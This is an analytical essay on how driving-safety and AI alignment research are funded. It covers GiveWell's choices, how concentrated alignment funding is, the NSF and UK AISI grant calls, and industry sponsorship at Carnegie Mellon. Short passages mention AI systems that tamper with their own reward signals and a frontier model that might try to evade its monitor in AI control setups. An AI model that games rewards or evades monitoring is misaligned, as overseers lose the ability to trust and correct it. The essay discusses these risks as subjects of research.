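| Department of Transportation proving grounds | US government | Ten sites chosen in January 2017; amount unknown | Unknown |
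| European Union and national programmes | Government | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mobility Transformation Center | University of Michigan and the state transport department | Unknown | University-based; exact share unknown |
| American Center for Mobility | State of Michigan and private organisations | Unknown | Unknown |
| Companies' internal research | Company | Unknown | Unknown |

The total funding for driving safety research is unknown, but someone could estimate the public part by going through the individual awards that US agencies publish and deciding which ones concern driving safety. The companies' part would be harder to estimate.

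The table shows that public and private money mix. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Research Partnerships Will Advance Safe and Effective AV Deployment* (2017) describes two sites in Michigan. The state and private organisations pay for the American Center for Mobility, a non-profit test site at Willow Run. The Mobility Transformation Center grew out of joint work by the University of Michigan and the state's transport department, which wanted to keep Michigan ahead in the car industry.

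Researchers at Mcity, the second centre's test track, worked on validation. They proposed that vehicles should have to be shown, with 80% confidence, to be 90% safer than human drivers. They also announced a test method that they said would be between 300 and 100,000 times faster than existing ones and could cut costs by up to 99.9%, to which Eno added the caveat "if proven". Still, a car-making state's economic interests led it to support research that a regulator would want.

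Eno also wrote that competition between companies had moved the technology forward but had left experts and information in "insulated silos". Eno wanted states and cities to pay for research at local universities, partly because universities can't check results they never see.

### Why GiveWell passed over driving

Philanthropists once considered paying for this research. GiveWell, which looks for where donations do the most good, published a short review of autonomous vehicles in May 2014. GiveWell (2014) cited an outside estimate, which it hadn't checked, that making half of US vehicles autonomous would save about 10,000 lives and $100 billion a year.

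GiveWell suspected from the start that autonomous driving research already had enough money and attention, and it spent its limited time looking for evidence against this. Its staff read several reports and interviewed the transport researcher Daniel Fagnant and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who both broadly thought that the research had enough funding. GiveWell concluded that companies had suitable incentives to do most of the research needed for deployment, and it moved on to other causes. It said it had "very limited confidence" in this judgement.

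I think the reasoning is mostly good. A carmaker that develops a safe driverless car can sell it, so it has a reason to pay for the research whether or not a charity does. Another million dollars from a donor adds a little to that large effort, but it may matter far more in a field where nobody can expect a profit.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published in August 2015, used the same short format but led to a different decision. By then GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were developing the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became a separate organisation and was then renamed Coefficient Giving. The version of the review on Coefficient Giving's site mentions only a few existing funders and institutes. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers, and two specialised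 institutes had budgets of about $1 million a year each.

The project added $1.186 million to Musk's money so that the Future of Life Institute could fund more proposals. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute's request for proposals was the field's first formal one, and the project gave the money partly to support it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the fuller argument in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, and defined this as AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Even a small chance of a catastrophe would then matter a great deal. Few people were working on the problem, and he thought academic AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive to start. His main doubt had been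 whether anyone could do useful work so early, but talking to researchers about specific technical problems, such as systems that tamper with their own reward signals, had reduced it.

Both decisions depended partly on who else had a reason to pay and partly on timing. In 2014, carmakers were promising self-driving cars by 2020, so companies were already spending money on them. Transformative AI might still have been a century away. Karnofsky expected many people to work on its risks once it was close, and wanted philanthropy to support the field before then.

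This argument for funding alignment is weaker now than it was in 2016. Customers want models that follow instructions, so AI companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment research. If GiveWell applied its 2014 reasoning to alignment research today, it would have to ask which parts companies would pay for anyway.

### Was GiveWell right about driving?

The forecasts were too optimistic. Fagnant told GiveWell that General Motors, Nissan, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz aimed to release cars with self-driving capabilities by 2020, and that these cars would probably drive themselves in most situations. In 2026, most private cars still have only driver-support functions. The delay doesn't show that the companies had poor incentives, because they may have spent a lot of money on a problem that was harder than they expected.

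The best evidence for GiveWell's judgement is that companies did eventually build vehicles that seem safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the company did not need money from GiveWell's donors. We can't tell from this whether more research funding would have produced these vehicles sooner, a question GiveWell listed among those it had left unanswered.

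The judgement looks worse when it comes to evidence that outsiders can use. Smith had told GiveWell, which put it in a footnote, that nobody was sure how safe the vehicles had to be or how to show that they were safe enough. More than eleven years later, the engineers, city officials and computer scientists who wrote to the Department of Transportation were still asking for data, held mostly by companies, on near misses, disengagements and rare failures.

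GiveWell could have predicted this from its own reasoning. A company that publishes its near misses pays to collect the data, helps its competitors, and gives lawyers material for lawsuits, so it will publish less than would be useful to everyone else. GiveWell asked whether companies had good incentives to do the research needed for deployment as a whole, which was too broad a question to reveal a gap in one part of that research.

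In GiveWell's defence, companies do publish some safety evidence, because people won't ride in cars they think are dangerous, and the Michigan test sites worked on validation too. Money also might not have fixed the problem, because a charity that pays professors to analyse near misses still can't make a company hand over the data. A law requiring disclosure might do more than a grant. Even Smith, when asked where philanthropists could help, instead suggested rules that would let smaller companies compete, demonstrations of driverless public transport, and regulation for unusual vehicles such as automated golf carts.

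GiveWell was probably right that the engineering of self-driving cars didn't need a large philanthropic funder, but it was too quick to treat independent evidence of safety as part of the same problem. A few million dollars a year for researchers who didn't depend on carmakers might have been well spent, although nobody has tested that.

### When one donor dominates, and when an industry does

We can measure how concentrated alignment funding is by squaring each funder's share $s_i$ of the total and adding up the squares. The inverse is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated:

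$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

By Manifund's figures, $N$ was about 1.8 in 2025. If every funder gave what Manifund expects in 2026, $N$ would rise to about 3.0 and Coefficient's share would fall from 72% to 54%. Part of that change comes from the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which researchers had no way to apply for as of November 2026. Without that money, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%.

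The number of funders can also be misleading, because some of the money comes from the same source. Moskovitz is paying for $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) thanks a "diverse group" of organisations for their 2025 commitments, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records a single Coefficient grant of $28.7 million from September 2025. If FAR.AI's total of over $30 million includes all of that grant, the other funders together may have supplied only a small part.

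Who chooses the grants, though, matters more for research agendas than whose money it is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in 2026, so different people judge where Moskovitz's money there should go. Coefficient, by contrast, directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. This added donors without adding as many independent opinions about what to fund.

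When one organisation makes so many of the choices, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient admits it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was then "playing catch-up". Its funding for technical safety research more than tripled the next year. In early 2024, the field's main funder could have rejected a good proposal for a reason unrelated to the proposal itself.

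The funder's preferences also affect which topics get money. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count from October 2024, found $28 million in technical safety grants, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The count took only a few hours, and most grants were classified by name, so the percentage could be off by a fair amount, but only a very large error would make evaluations a minor topic. The count doesn't show that the money changed anyone's research agenda, since Coefficient may have received more good proposals on evaluations than on anything else.

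In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff explain that they closed a request for proposals to spend more time finding people to fill gaps. That may well be a better use of their time, but academics without connections to the funder lose one of the few ways to get its attention. The funder's plans can also change within a year. In March 2026, its CEO warned in a letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September the funder expected it to almost triple.

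Coefficient agrees with much of this criticism. It calls its share of the field "concentrated", says that other funders can correct its blind spots, and praises the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund for supporting technical work before Coefficient did. Many of its grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another funder can allow Coefficient to give one more. Its CEO warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

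Coefficient's main reply is that the field has too little money, and that it dominates because others give so little. This is a good answer to people who want it to give less, since halving its grants would make the field less concentrated but leave many researchers without jobs. It is a weaker answer to people who want more decision-makers to allocate the same money, as they do with Moskovitz's at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient's own claims support spreading out these decisions. It says it can usually find other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good projects.

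Industry dominance causes a different problem, because the many driving companies share some incentives. Each wants vehicles on the road, and each would rather not give rivals its data. One company's mistake about a promising technology needn't stop another from trying it, but no single company could correct the shortage of shared safety data, because researchers would learn little about the others from a registry of one company's near misses. Coefficient, by contrast, could start funding a topic within weeks of deciding it had neglected it. It approved one recent $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

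## Who won three calls for alignment proposals

Professors without a grant as large as Redwood's can still apply to open calls, and the winners of three such calls are public. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran one in 2022 for alignment projects on deep learning. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the winners of its Alignment Project in early 2026. The NSF programme matters most here because Open Philanthropy, which funds alignment research, helped pay for it, and researchers who study robots and vehicles won much of the money.

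| | Open Philanthropy, 2022 | NSF, from 2023 | Alignment Project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $16.6M | $20M planned over two rounds; $10.9M awarded in the first | £27M |
| Subject | Deep learning projects that could help with alignment | Rigorous safety for systems that contain machine learning | Alignment, from any discipline |
| Winners | 24 named | 11 in the first round | 60 |
| Average award | About $690,000 at most | About $990,000 | About £450,000 |

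### The 2022 call

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, all but one at universities or academic institutes. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on better uses of human feedback, six on interpretability, and two on measuring and forecasting risks. The remaining recipient, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, is categorized under "other".

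The list has no project titles, so we can't tell from it how far the winners moved from their earlier research. Many probably didn't have to move far. Dan Klein at Berkeley and Mohit Iyyer at Massachusetts, for instance, were already language researchers, and someone who trains language models can start studying whether the models are truthful without buying a robot or changing fields. In the choice model's terms, their switching costs were low. Open Philanthropy could expect relevant work from such people quickly, but we can't tell how much of it they would have done without the funding.

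### What NSF asked for

NSF published its call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. The call offered up to $800,000 for "foundation" projects and up to $1.5 million for larger "synergy" projects. Open Philanthropy recommended giving NSF $5 million to regrant through the programme, a quarter of the planned total, and classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

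Parts of the call would have been familiar to an alignment researcher. NSF warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and welcomed methods for interpreting the internal logic of learned models. But applicants had to define "end-to-end" safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan a rigorous test. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF ruled out research on defending systems against adversaries, and projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance.

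These terms suit control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine within limits. A control theorist can write the machine's state at time $t$ as $x_t$, choose a set $S$ of safe states, and try to prove that

$$P(x_t \in S \text{ for all } t \le T) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $T$ is how long the machine runs and $\delta$ is the small chance of failure that the designer accepts. For a car, $S$ might contain every state in which the car isn't touching anything. Nobody knows how to write down $S$ for a chatbot, because whether a sentence does harm depends on who reads it and why. A robotics professor could therefore answer the call with familiar tools, while a language-model researcher had to begin with an unsolved problem.

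The winners' backgrounds fit this explanation. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's investigators at the University of Pennsylvania, most of them came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. But NSF doesn't publish rejected proposals, so language-model researchers may have applied and lost, or may never have applied.

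### The first 11 projects, and some later ones

The middle column below groups the projects based on NSF's short summaries. The last column adds details from award abstracts and the winners' own accounts.

| Universities | Main subject | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Generative AI | – |
| UCLA, Illinois | Generative AI | – |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots, including self-driving cars | – |
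| Virginia | Stress-testing self-driving software | Tests in a driving simulator |
| Nebraska, Augusta | Verifying autonomous systems | Planned tests on small self-driving cars |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Control | Aimed at air and ground vehicles |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Control | Planned test on a four-legged robot |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Robots that rely on cameras |
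| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning | – |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems | – |
| Wisconsin | Robustness to unfamiliar data | Driving examples, and some work on foundation models |

NSF's summaries mention self-driving vehicles in only two projects, but the fuller records show that at least four have a clear driving application. The abstract of Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* mentions collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, and describes planned tests on F1Tenth, a set of small autonomous cars. Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang (2025) target autonomous air and ground vehicles in *DeSimplex*, focusing on avoiding collisions.

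The Wisconsin project could count towards either field. A slide in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) shows a model trained on driving scenes that labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95% confidence and judges it safe to keep driving. The slide links to a video of a Tesla nearly hitting a train. But one of the project's three strands concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

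A later listing for an award on small autonomous cars is probably the Nebraska–Augusta award under a new number. FindGrants, a website that collects grant listings, shows it as award 2612141, with an identical abstract. NSF may have issued the new number because an investigator changed universities. Counting it separately would overstate how much driving research the programme funded.

Other awards did add driving research. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* describes a project led by Tianyi Zhang to find traffic scenarios likely to cause collisions, then diagnose and repair the software module at fault. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, plan experiments with robotic cars in a scaled-down city. Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach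 for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, gives driving as one example, alongside warehouses and wildfire prevention.

### The winners before and after

Nikolai Matni, of the Pennsylvania–Berkeley project, was already working on something similar. Matni (2024) presents research on control systems that rely on perception, funded by an NSF grant with a much earlier number. Its examples are self-driving cars, search and rescue, and bomb disposal.

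In the newer project, with George Pappas, the researchers train a robot before deployment on difficulties they can predict. After deployment, the robot checks for anything outside that training, and the researchers use what it encounters to improve the next design. Matni told Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, that some people use "end-to-end" to mean a guarantee on the full system rather than its separate parts, while this team means the whole cycle of design and deployment. The team's version is a real research idea, but it also shows how loosely an existing agenda can fit a funder's phrase.

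Mallon's article for the university begins with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but the planned test uses a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue mission, so the publicity looks like relabelling. The research fit NSF's call well from the start, because NSF had asked for ways to notice unexpected hazards during deployment.

Naira Hovakimyan's team at Illinois also drew on an existing connection. Its partner in South Carolina is a former postdoc from Hovakimyan's lab, according to Illinois MechSE, Hovakimyan's department. Their design pairs a learned controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a more cautious verified one. A monitor switches to the verified controller when the vehicle nears the edge of its safe region.

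By February 2025 the team listed seven papers, plus two in preparation. One on flying a quadrotor in strong winds and another on overconfident robot maps fit the project well. A method for turning a single video into an interactive game environment is less obviously connected, though simulated environments can help with testing. Several papers appeared at 2024 conferences, which usually take submissions months ahead, so the team may have done much of the work before the award could affect it. The grant was another good match, but the list of papers probably overstates its effect.

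Sharon Li at Wisconsin had little need to relabel existing research for the safety programme. Li already studied how models handle data unlike their training data, and NSF had listed unjustified confidence on such data among the failures it wanted researchers to prevent. The project looks more like relabelling at first because its title, "Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild", resembles that of an NSF early-career award Li had received earlier, in June 2023, for "Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild".

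Li's group later moved closer to alignment with a 2025 paper on how multimodal language models (which take images as well as text) handle unfamiliar inputs. We can't attribute this shift to NSF, because Schmidt Sciences also funded Li to develop formal confidence guarantees for language models' outputs, and many machine-learning researchers turned to language models in these years without a safety grant.

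The other Pennsylvania project is a more likely case of relabelling. *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* (Jayaraman, 2025) describes a way to specify long tasks for robots that learn from images. More than a year after the award, safety constraints, online safety interventions and "Real robots!" were still listed as future work. It would be unfair to judge the project on that alone, because synergy grants could last four years and a robot needs a way to represent a task before anyone can add constraints to it.

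Researchers can also relabel other work as driving research. Peng, Shi and Yang list five papers under their project *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, but only one has driving in its title. Others explain image models' predictions, including predictions about tumours. Better explanations could eventually make self-driving cars safer. Peng attended the NSF programme's workshop, but the project page gives no award number, so this may not be one of the programme's grants.

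None of these cases shows a researcher changing fields because of the NSF money. Virginia's project is the most straightforward. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to make other simulated road users provoke failures in driving software, as the researchers had proposed.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's call had a wider reach, drawing more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. Staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and explain how the research would lead to safer AI. That help could make a relabelled proposal relevant to alignment, or it could just teach applicants what the reviewers wanted to read.

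NSF's terms favoured people who already had a mathematical definition of safety, while UK AISI encouraged people to bring the tools of other disciplines. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, are studying what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget, and how that might shape its behaviour. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian winners, including Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta. Jiang plans to use the statistics of rare events to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect. Researchers in autonomous driving have a similar problem with serious crashes.

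These researchers are keeping their methods and changing the problem they study. That costs less than retraining a whole lab, but it is more than relabelling existing work if the new problem requires new results. It may be the most realistic kind of change for a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds to fund.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford is harder to classify. Ganguli had also won money in 2022, for interpretability. They are testing a training method, developed by Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. This might let developers steer training towards aligned models. The project will also examine whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance, which would interest any AI company. Under NSF's rules, the team would have had to show that safety was more than a side effect.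 The project is alignment research if the steering experiments go ahead, but if only the work on faster training continues, it will look much like general AI research relabelled as alignment.

The money comes from governments, charities and companies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were partners when the project launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). That is 21% of the total and enough for about 12 average grants.

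OpenAI says it had no influence on the selection process and that its money lets UK AISI fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. If so, the contribution came too late to shape what these applicants proposed, but it could still influence what researchers propose next. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. The projects in economics, statistics and physics fit that division of labour well, though the institute had its own reasons for wanting many disciplines.

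### Did the NSF money miss its aim?

The first NSF round can look like a poor result to a donor worried about advanced AI, because only two of the 11 projects centred on generative models. Some of the winners might also have got federal money without this programme, since NSF already funded research on cyber-physical systems. The workshop's organisers also thought the group needed broadening, so they invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing to join.

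Open Philanthropy's contribution looks better when measured in dollars. Two average awards total about $2 million, and one round's share of its $5 million contribution was $2.5 million. If both rounds had the same mix, Open Philanthropy spent $5 million and helped to fund about $4 million of research on generative models, with NSF paying for most of the other research. This is only a good deal if NSF wouldn't have funded the generative model projects otherwise, which nobody outside NSF can check.

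The more hopeful reading is that the programme brought people into AI safety who know how to build machines that fail safely. Hovakimyan's design resembles a common idea in AI control research, where a weaker but trusted model monitors a stronger one that isn't fully trusted. Engineers have a lot of experience with backup controllers, and alignment researchers might save time by learning from it.

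The analogy has a serious weakness, however, because a learned flight controller may fail but won't try to work out how to evade its monitor, as a frontier model might. NSF probably had outside attackers in mind when it excluded research on adversaries, but the exclusion still gave control theorists little reason to work on the case where the system itself is the adversary.

Formal verification also has trouble scaling up. Xiang (2025), in *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, reports the first year of Augusta's work, which included compressing neural networks without losing their safety properties. If $f_1$ is the original network, $f_2$ the compressed one and $X$ the set of permitted inputs, the largest difference between their outputs is

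$$\rho = \max_{x \in X}\lVert f_1(x)-f_2(x)\rVert$$

If the original network's output always stays more than $\rho$ away from anything unsafe, the compressed network is safe on those inputs too. This is much stronger than passing a test because it covers every input in $X$. But Xiang's examples are image classifiers, and the year's other experiments used handwriting motions and an industrial robot, so none yet involved cars. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that researchers struggle to prove strong bounds of this kind for large language models.

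A little evidence suggests the two communities are mixing. Greg Durrett, a language researcher who won money in Open Philanthropy's 2022 call, was a discussion leader at the NSF workshop, and *Science of Safe AI* includes questions about AI agents and reasoning models in its research agenda. The evidence would be more convincing if several of the control theorists had since published on frontier models, or if alignment researchers had adopted their methods.

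On balance, NSF got what it asked for, since most of the winners fit its call for rigorous safety in systems that learn. But the call didn't match the purpose under which Open Philanthropy classed the money. If Open Philanthropy wanted control theorists to work on frontier models, the call needed to require that, and fewer of them would probably have applied.

### What became of the programmes

The 2022 call was a single round of grants, and Coefficient has also closed a later request for proposals on technical safety. NSF now lists its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme as archived. Augusta's $270,913 share of its project's funding was due to end on 30 November 2026, and Tianyi Zhang's award runs until September 2027.

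When UK AISI announced its 60 winners, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. According to its *The Alignment Project* page, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The four Canadian winners each have $165,000 for one year, with a possible second-year extension. A professor can try out a new problem with that amount, but it is not much funding for building a lab.

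## Company sponsorship and hiring in driving research

A company can give a driving researcher access to a fleet of self-driving cars, which government grants rarely include. It can also offer the researcher a job. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which has worked on autonomous driving since the 1980s, has experienced both.

### How sponsored research works

The simplest way for a company to support a university is to make a gift, perhaps for a professorship, that isn't tied to a particular project. It can also pay an annual fee to join a membership programme, which usually provides events, introductions to students and early news of results. To fund a specific project, it pays for *sponsored research*, university research under an agreement that sets topics, rights or deliverables. In practice these arrangements overlap. According to UIDP's *Corporate Affiliate Programs Guide* (2017),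 a membership agreement can be anything from a simple letter to a complex formal contract covering intellectual property.

A company and a university begin a sponsored project by negotiating what the researchers will do. Carnegie Mellon University (2018) tells companies in its sponsor guide that it works with them on a "mutually agreeable scope of work". A professor can therefore refuse a topic, but the company can then fund research elsewhere.

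Once both sides have signed, the company has limited control over the resulting inventions. Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Terms Sheet*, the university owns whatever its own staff invent, and either side can use joint inventions without asking the other. The company can try out the university's inventions internally and, for 180 days after learning of one, has the first chance to negotiate a commercial licence. The university keeps ownership partly so that no sponsor can block its professors from continuing their own research.

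The company also has 30 days to review papers before publication for its confidential information and anything it might want to patent, and it can ask for up to 60 more days to file the patents. A paper could therefore be delayed by 90 days, which is a problem if a rival lab has the same idea but is much too short to suppress a result. Student theses are exempt. These terms seem fairly ordinary, since a template agreement from the Massachusetts eHealth Institute, MeHI (2022), has the same 30-day review and a further delay of 30 or 60 days.

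The confidentiality rule could matter more than the delay. A sponsor can't remove a finding just because it is embarrassing, but it can remove its own confidential information, which a finding about how often its cars fail might depend on.

Either side can end the agreement with 60 days' notice. The company then pays for the work already done and for any commitments the university can't cancel. The terms don't specify whether a doctoral student's remaining years count as one. A doctorate takes several years, so a careful professor would want other funding available before putting a student on a company's project.

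These are standard terms, and a company may negotiate different ones. But if most agreements look like this, sponsors influence research agendas mainly when the two sides choose a topic and when the sponsor decides whether to renew, and the resulting papers would show little sign of this influence.

### Uber hires from Carnegie Mellon

In February 2015, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership with the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber would open a technology centre near the campus and work with the university's staff and students, mainly on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy. Some of this research would take place at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center. Uber also promised to fund professorships and graduate fellowships.

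Uber then hired 40 people from the robotics centre, which had employed just over 100 engineers and scientists. *This may be Uber’s most controversial move yet* (Kell, 2015) cites a count of 34 engineers and six principal investigators, the people who lead funded projects. Uber had offered some of the scientists hundreds of thousands of dollars.

That September, Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and PhD students. But a year after announcing their partnership, the two had not worked together on any project, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). "This is just something we haven't gotten around to," said Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science.

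Herman Herman, the robotics centre's director, thought Uber gave the money because it had realised how much its hiring had hurt. That may be partly true, but Uber had promised in the original announcement to fund professorships and fellowships, so the university would probably have received some of the money anyway.

The centre's projects brought in an average of $27 million a year in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, and the university projected $14 million for the following year. Fortune attributes the lost revenue to the departure of scientists who led funded projects. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but contract income can vary a lot from year to year, and a five-year average hides that variation. The centre also no longer had to pay the 40 people who had left, so the financial damage was smaller than the fall in income.

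Losing project leaders probably affects research agendas more than losing money. A grant usually pays for a particular person's plan, so the topic may be dropped if that person leaves. The people Uber hired presumably kept working on self-driving cars, but for a company that had no duty to publish their findings. It is unclear whether safety research suffered more than the centre's other work, because public accounts of the hiring don't identify the projects that ended.

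The university partly recovered. It won four federal projects worth more than $11 million over three years and expected the centre's income to rise to $17 million. Moore said he was "very happy" with the outcome.

Uber's partnership with the University of Arizona, which began in August 2015 and covered similar topics, went better. Research was under way by March 2016, and a dean there said Uber had neither hired the college's staff nor made a gift. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that hiring a lab's project leaders is a bad way to start a joint project with it. Uber's relationship with Carnegie Mellon eventually improved, and by 2019 the company was paying for research on campus.

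### Argo AI's centre

Carnegie Mellon's next big partner was Argo AI, a self-driving car company. Former staff of the same robotics centre and other Carnegie Mellon alumni had founded it in 2016, according to Transport Topics' *Pittsburgh Tech Firm Argo AI, Carnegie Mellon Team on Autonomous Research Center*. In June 2019 Argo promised the university $15 million over five years for a research centre named after the company.

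According to *Carnegie Mellon, Argo AI Form Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research* (Spice, 2019), the centre planned to study how to combine data from different sensors, understand scenes in three dimensions, use maps for perception, simulate cities, and predict what other road users will do. It would also work on imitation and reinforcement learning, and on "robust validation of software". Researchers would publish their findings openly.

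The principal investigator, Deva Ramanan, was both a professor at the university and head of machine learning at Argo, the sponsor. This was useful because he knew which problems Argo's cars had. His dual role doesn't show that Argo dictated any topics, but it makes it very hard for an outsider to tell whether a topic came from his academic work or from the company.

Researchers at CMU's Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research seem to have had a lot of freedom, judging by their papers. The centre's page *Capstone Projects* (2019), which it last changed in October 2022, includes its publications. The 32 most recent are from 2021 and 2022, and most concern detecting objects, tracking them, forecasting their movements or reconstructing them in 3D. One is about building 3D models for virtual fly-throughs, which has no obvious use in a robotaxi. A company with tight control over the agenda would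 probably not have paid for that work.

But the list has very little on showing that a car is safe. Only one of the 32 titles mentions validation, and that paper is about estimating how well a classifier recognises rare categories. Two others mention safety, one about merging into traffic and one about planning a vehicle's path. None of the titles mentions ethics, although *Argo AI to invest $15M in research lab at CMU* (Linder, 2019) reported that the centre would also explore ethical questions, and that Pittsburgh's mayor suggested, somewhat jokingly, that it employ philosophers.

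Counting titles slightly understates the centre's work on safety. At least four papers are about rare categories, including one on detecting uncommon objects in 3D, and rare objects are a serious safety problem for a system that learns from examples. Many of the authors were computer-vision researchers who would probably have written papers on detection and tracking for any sponsor. Argo may have influenced the agenda more by choosing whom to fund than by telling them what to do.

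### What happened after Argo closed

Argo shut down in October 2022, about 40 months into the five-year agreement. Fortune (2022) reported that Ford, one of Argo's two main investors, had decided to spend its money on driver-assistance technology it could sell sooner, and that Volkswagen followed. Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Argo had about 2,000 employees, more than 800 of them in Pittsburgh, according to CBS News.

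Argo's closure also removed a sponsor that Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign For America’s AV Future* (2022) describes as known for paying more attention than its rivals to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

There is no public figure for how much of the $15 million the university received. If Argo paid in equal instalments, it would have paid about $10 million by the time it closed, leaving $5 million for the last 20 months unpaid.

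The centre survived, at least on paper, but dropped Argo's name and became the CMU Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research (2019). Its home page, last edited in September 2023, describes its subject as "advanced perception and next-generation decision-making algorithms", the same words as the 2019 announcement. The page lists three themes: 3D scene understanding, modelling how road users behave, and end-to-end learning, which includes validation as a subtopic.

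The unchanged description suggests that these topics were the researchers' own interests, or had become so by the time Argo closed. If Argo had pushed them into the topics, they might have gone back to other work after the closure, or moved to driver assistance as Ford's funding did. This evidence is weak, because university web pages often stay the same for years after the research has changed.

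The evidence is better for one researcher, Andrew Saba, who co-wrote a 2022 workshop paper with Ramanan and others on controlling autonomous racing cars. The centre included that paper in its list. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), which appeared almost two years after Argo closed, describes the software of a student-led racing team and says that the Argo centre supports both Saba and Ramanan. Some of Argo's money may have lasted that long, or the acknowledgement may date from an earlier draft. Either way, Saba was still publishing on the same subject. It is much less clear what happened to the centre's other students. Those who had hoped to work for Argo had to look elsewhere, at the same time as hundreds of its engineers.

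Carnegie Mellon University continued to set up company-backed centres, announcing one with the chipmaker NVIDIA in October 2024. An NVIDIA engineer would work alongside the researchers and give them early access to new technology.

### The case for working with companies

In 2019, Ramanan gave a good reason for universities to accept sponsors that can disappear with little notice. "The university doesn't have the resources to manage a fleet of autonomous vehicles," he says in Xconomy's *Carnegie Mellon, Argo AI Form $15M Self-Driving Car Research Center*. A fleet needs mechanics, sensors, constant software updates and storage for an enormous amount of data. Argo already had all of this, and offered students its vehicles and data sets as well as money.

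The money was also large by academic standards. Argo's pledge came to $3 million a year, while the largest four-year grants in NSF's later programme on safe learning systems came to $375,000 a year. A lab that refused company money would have to hold eight of those grants at once to match Argo's funding.

A company's engineers also know what goes wrong on real roads. The 2019 announcement said the centre should work on winter weather and construction zones. Six years later, the Computing Community Consortium asked the US government for research on driving in snow and ice, and in 2026 Waymo had to recall its cars for driving into closed freeway lanes. The sponsor had chosen problems that independent experts and events later showed to be important. A professor working only with tidy public data might have taken longer to notice them.

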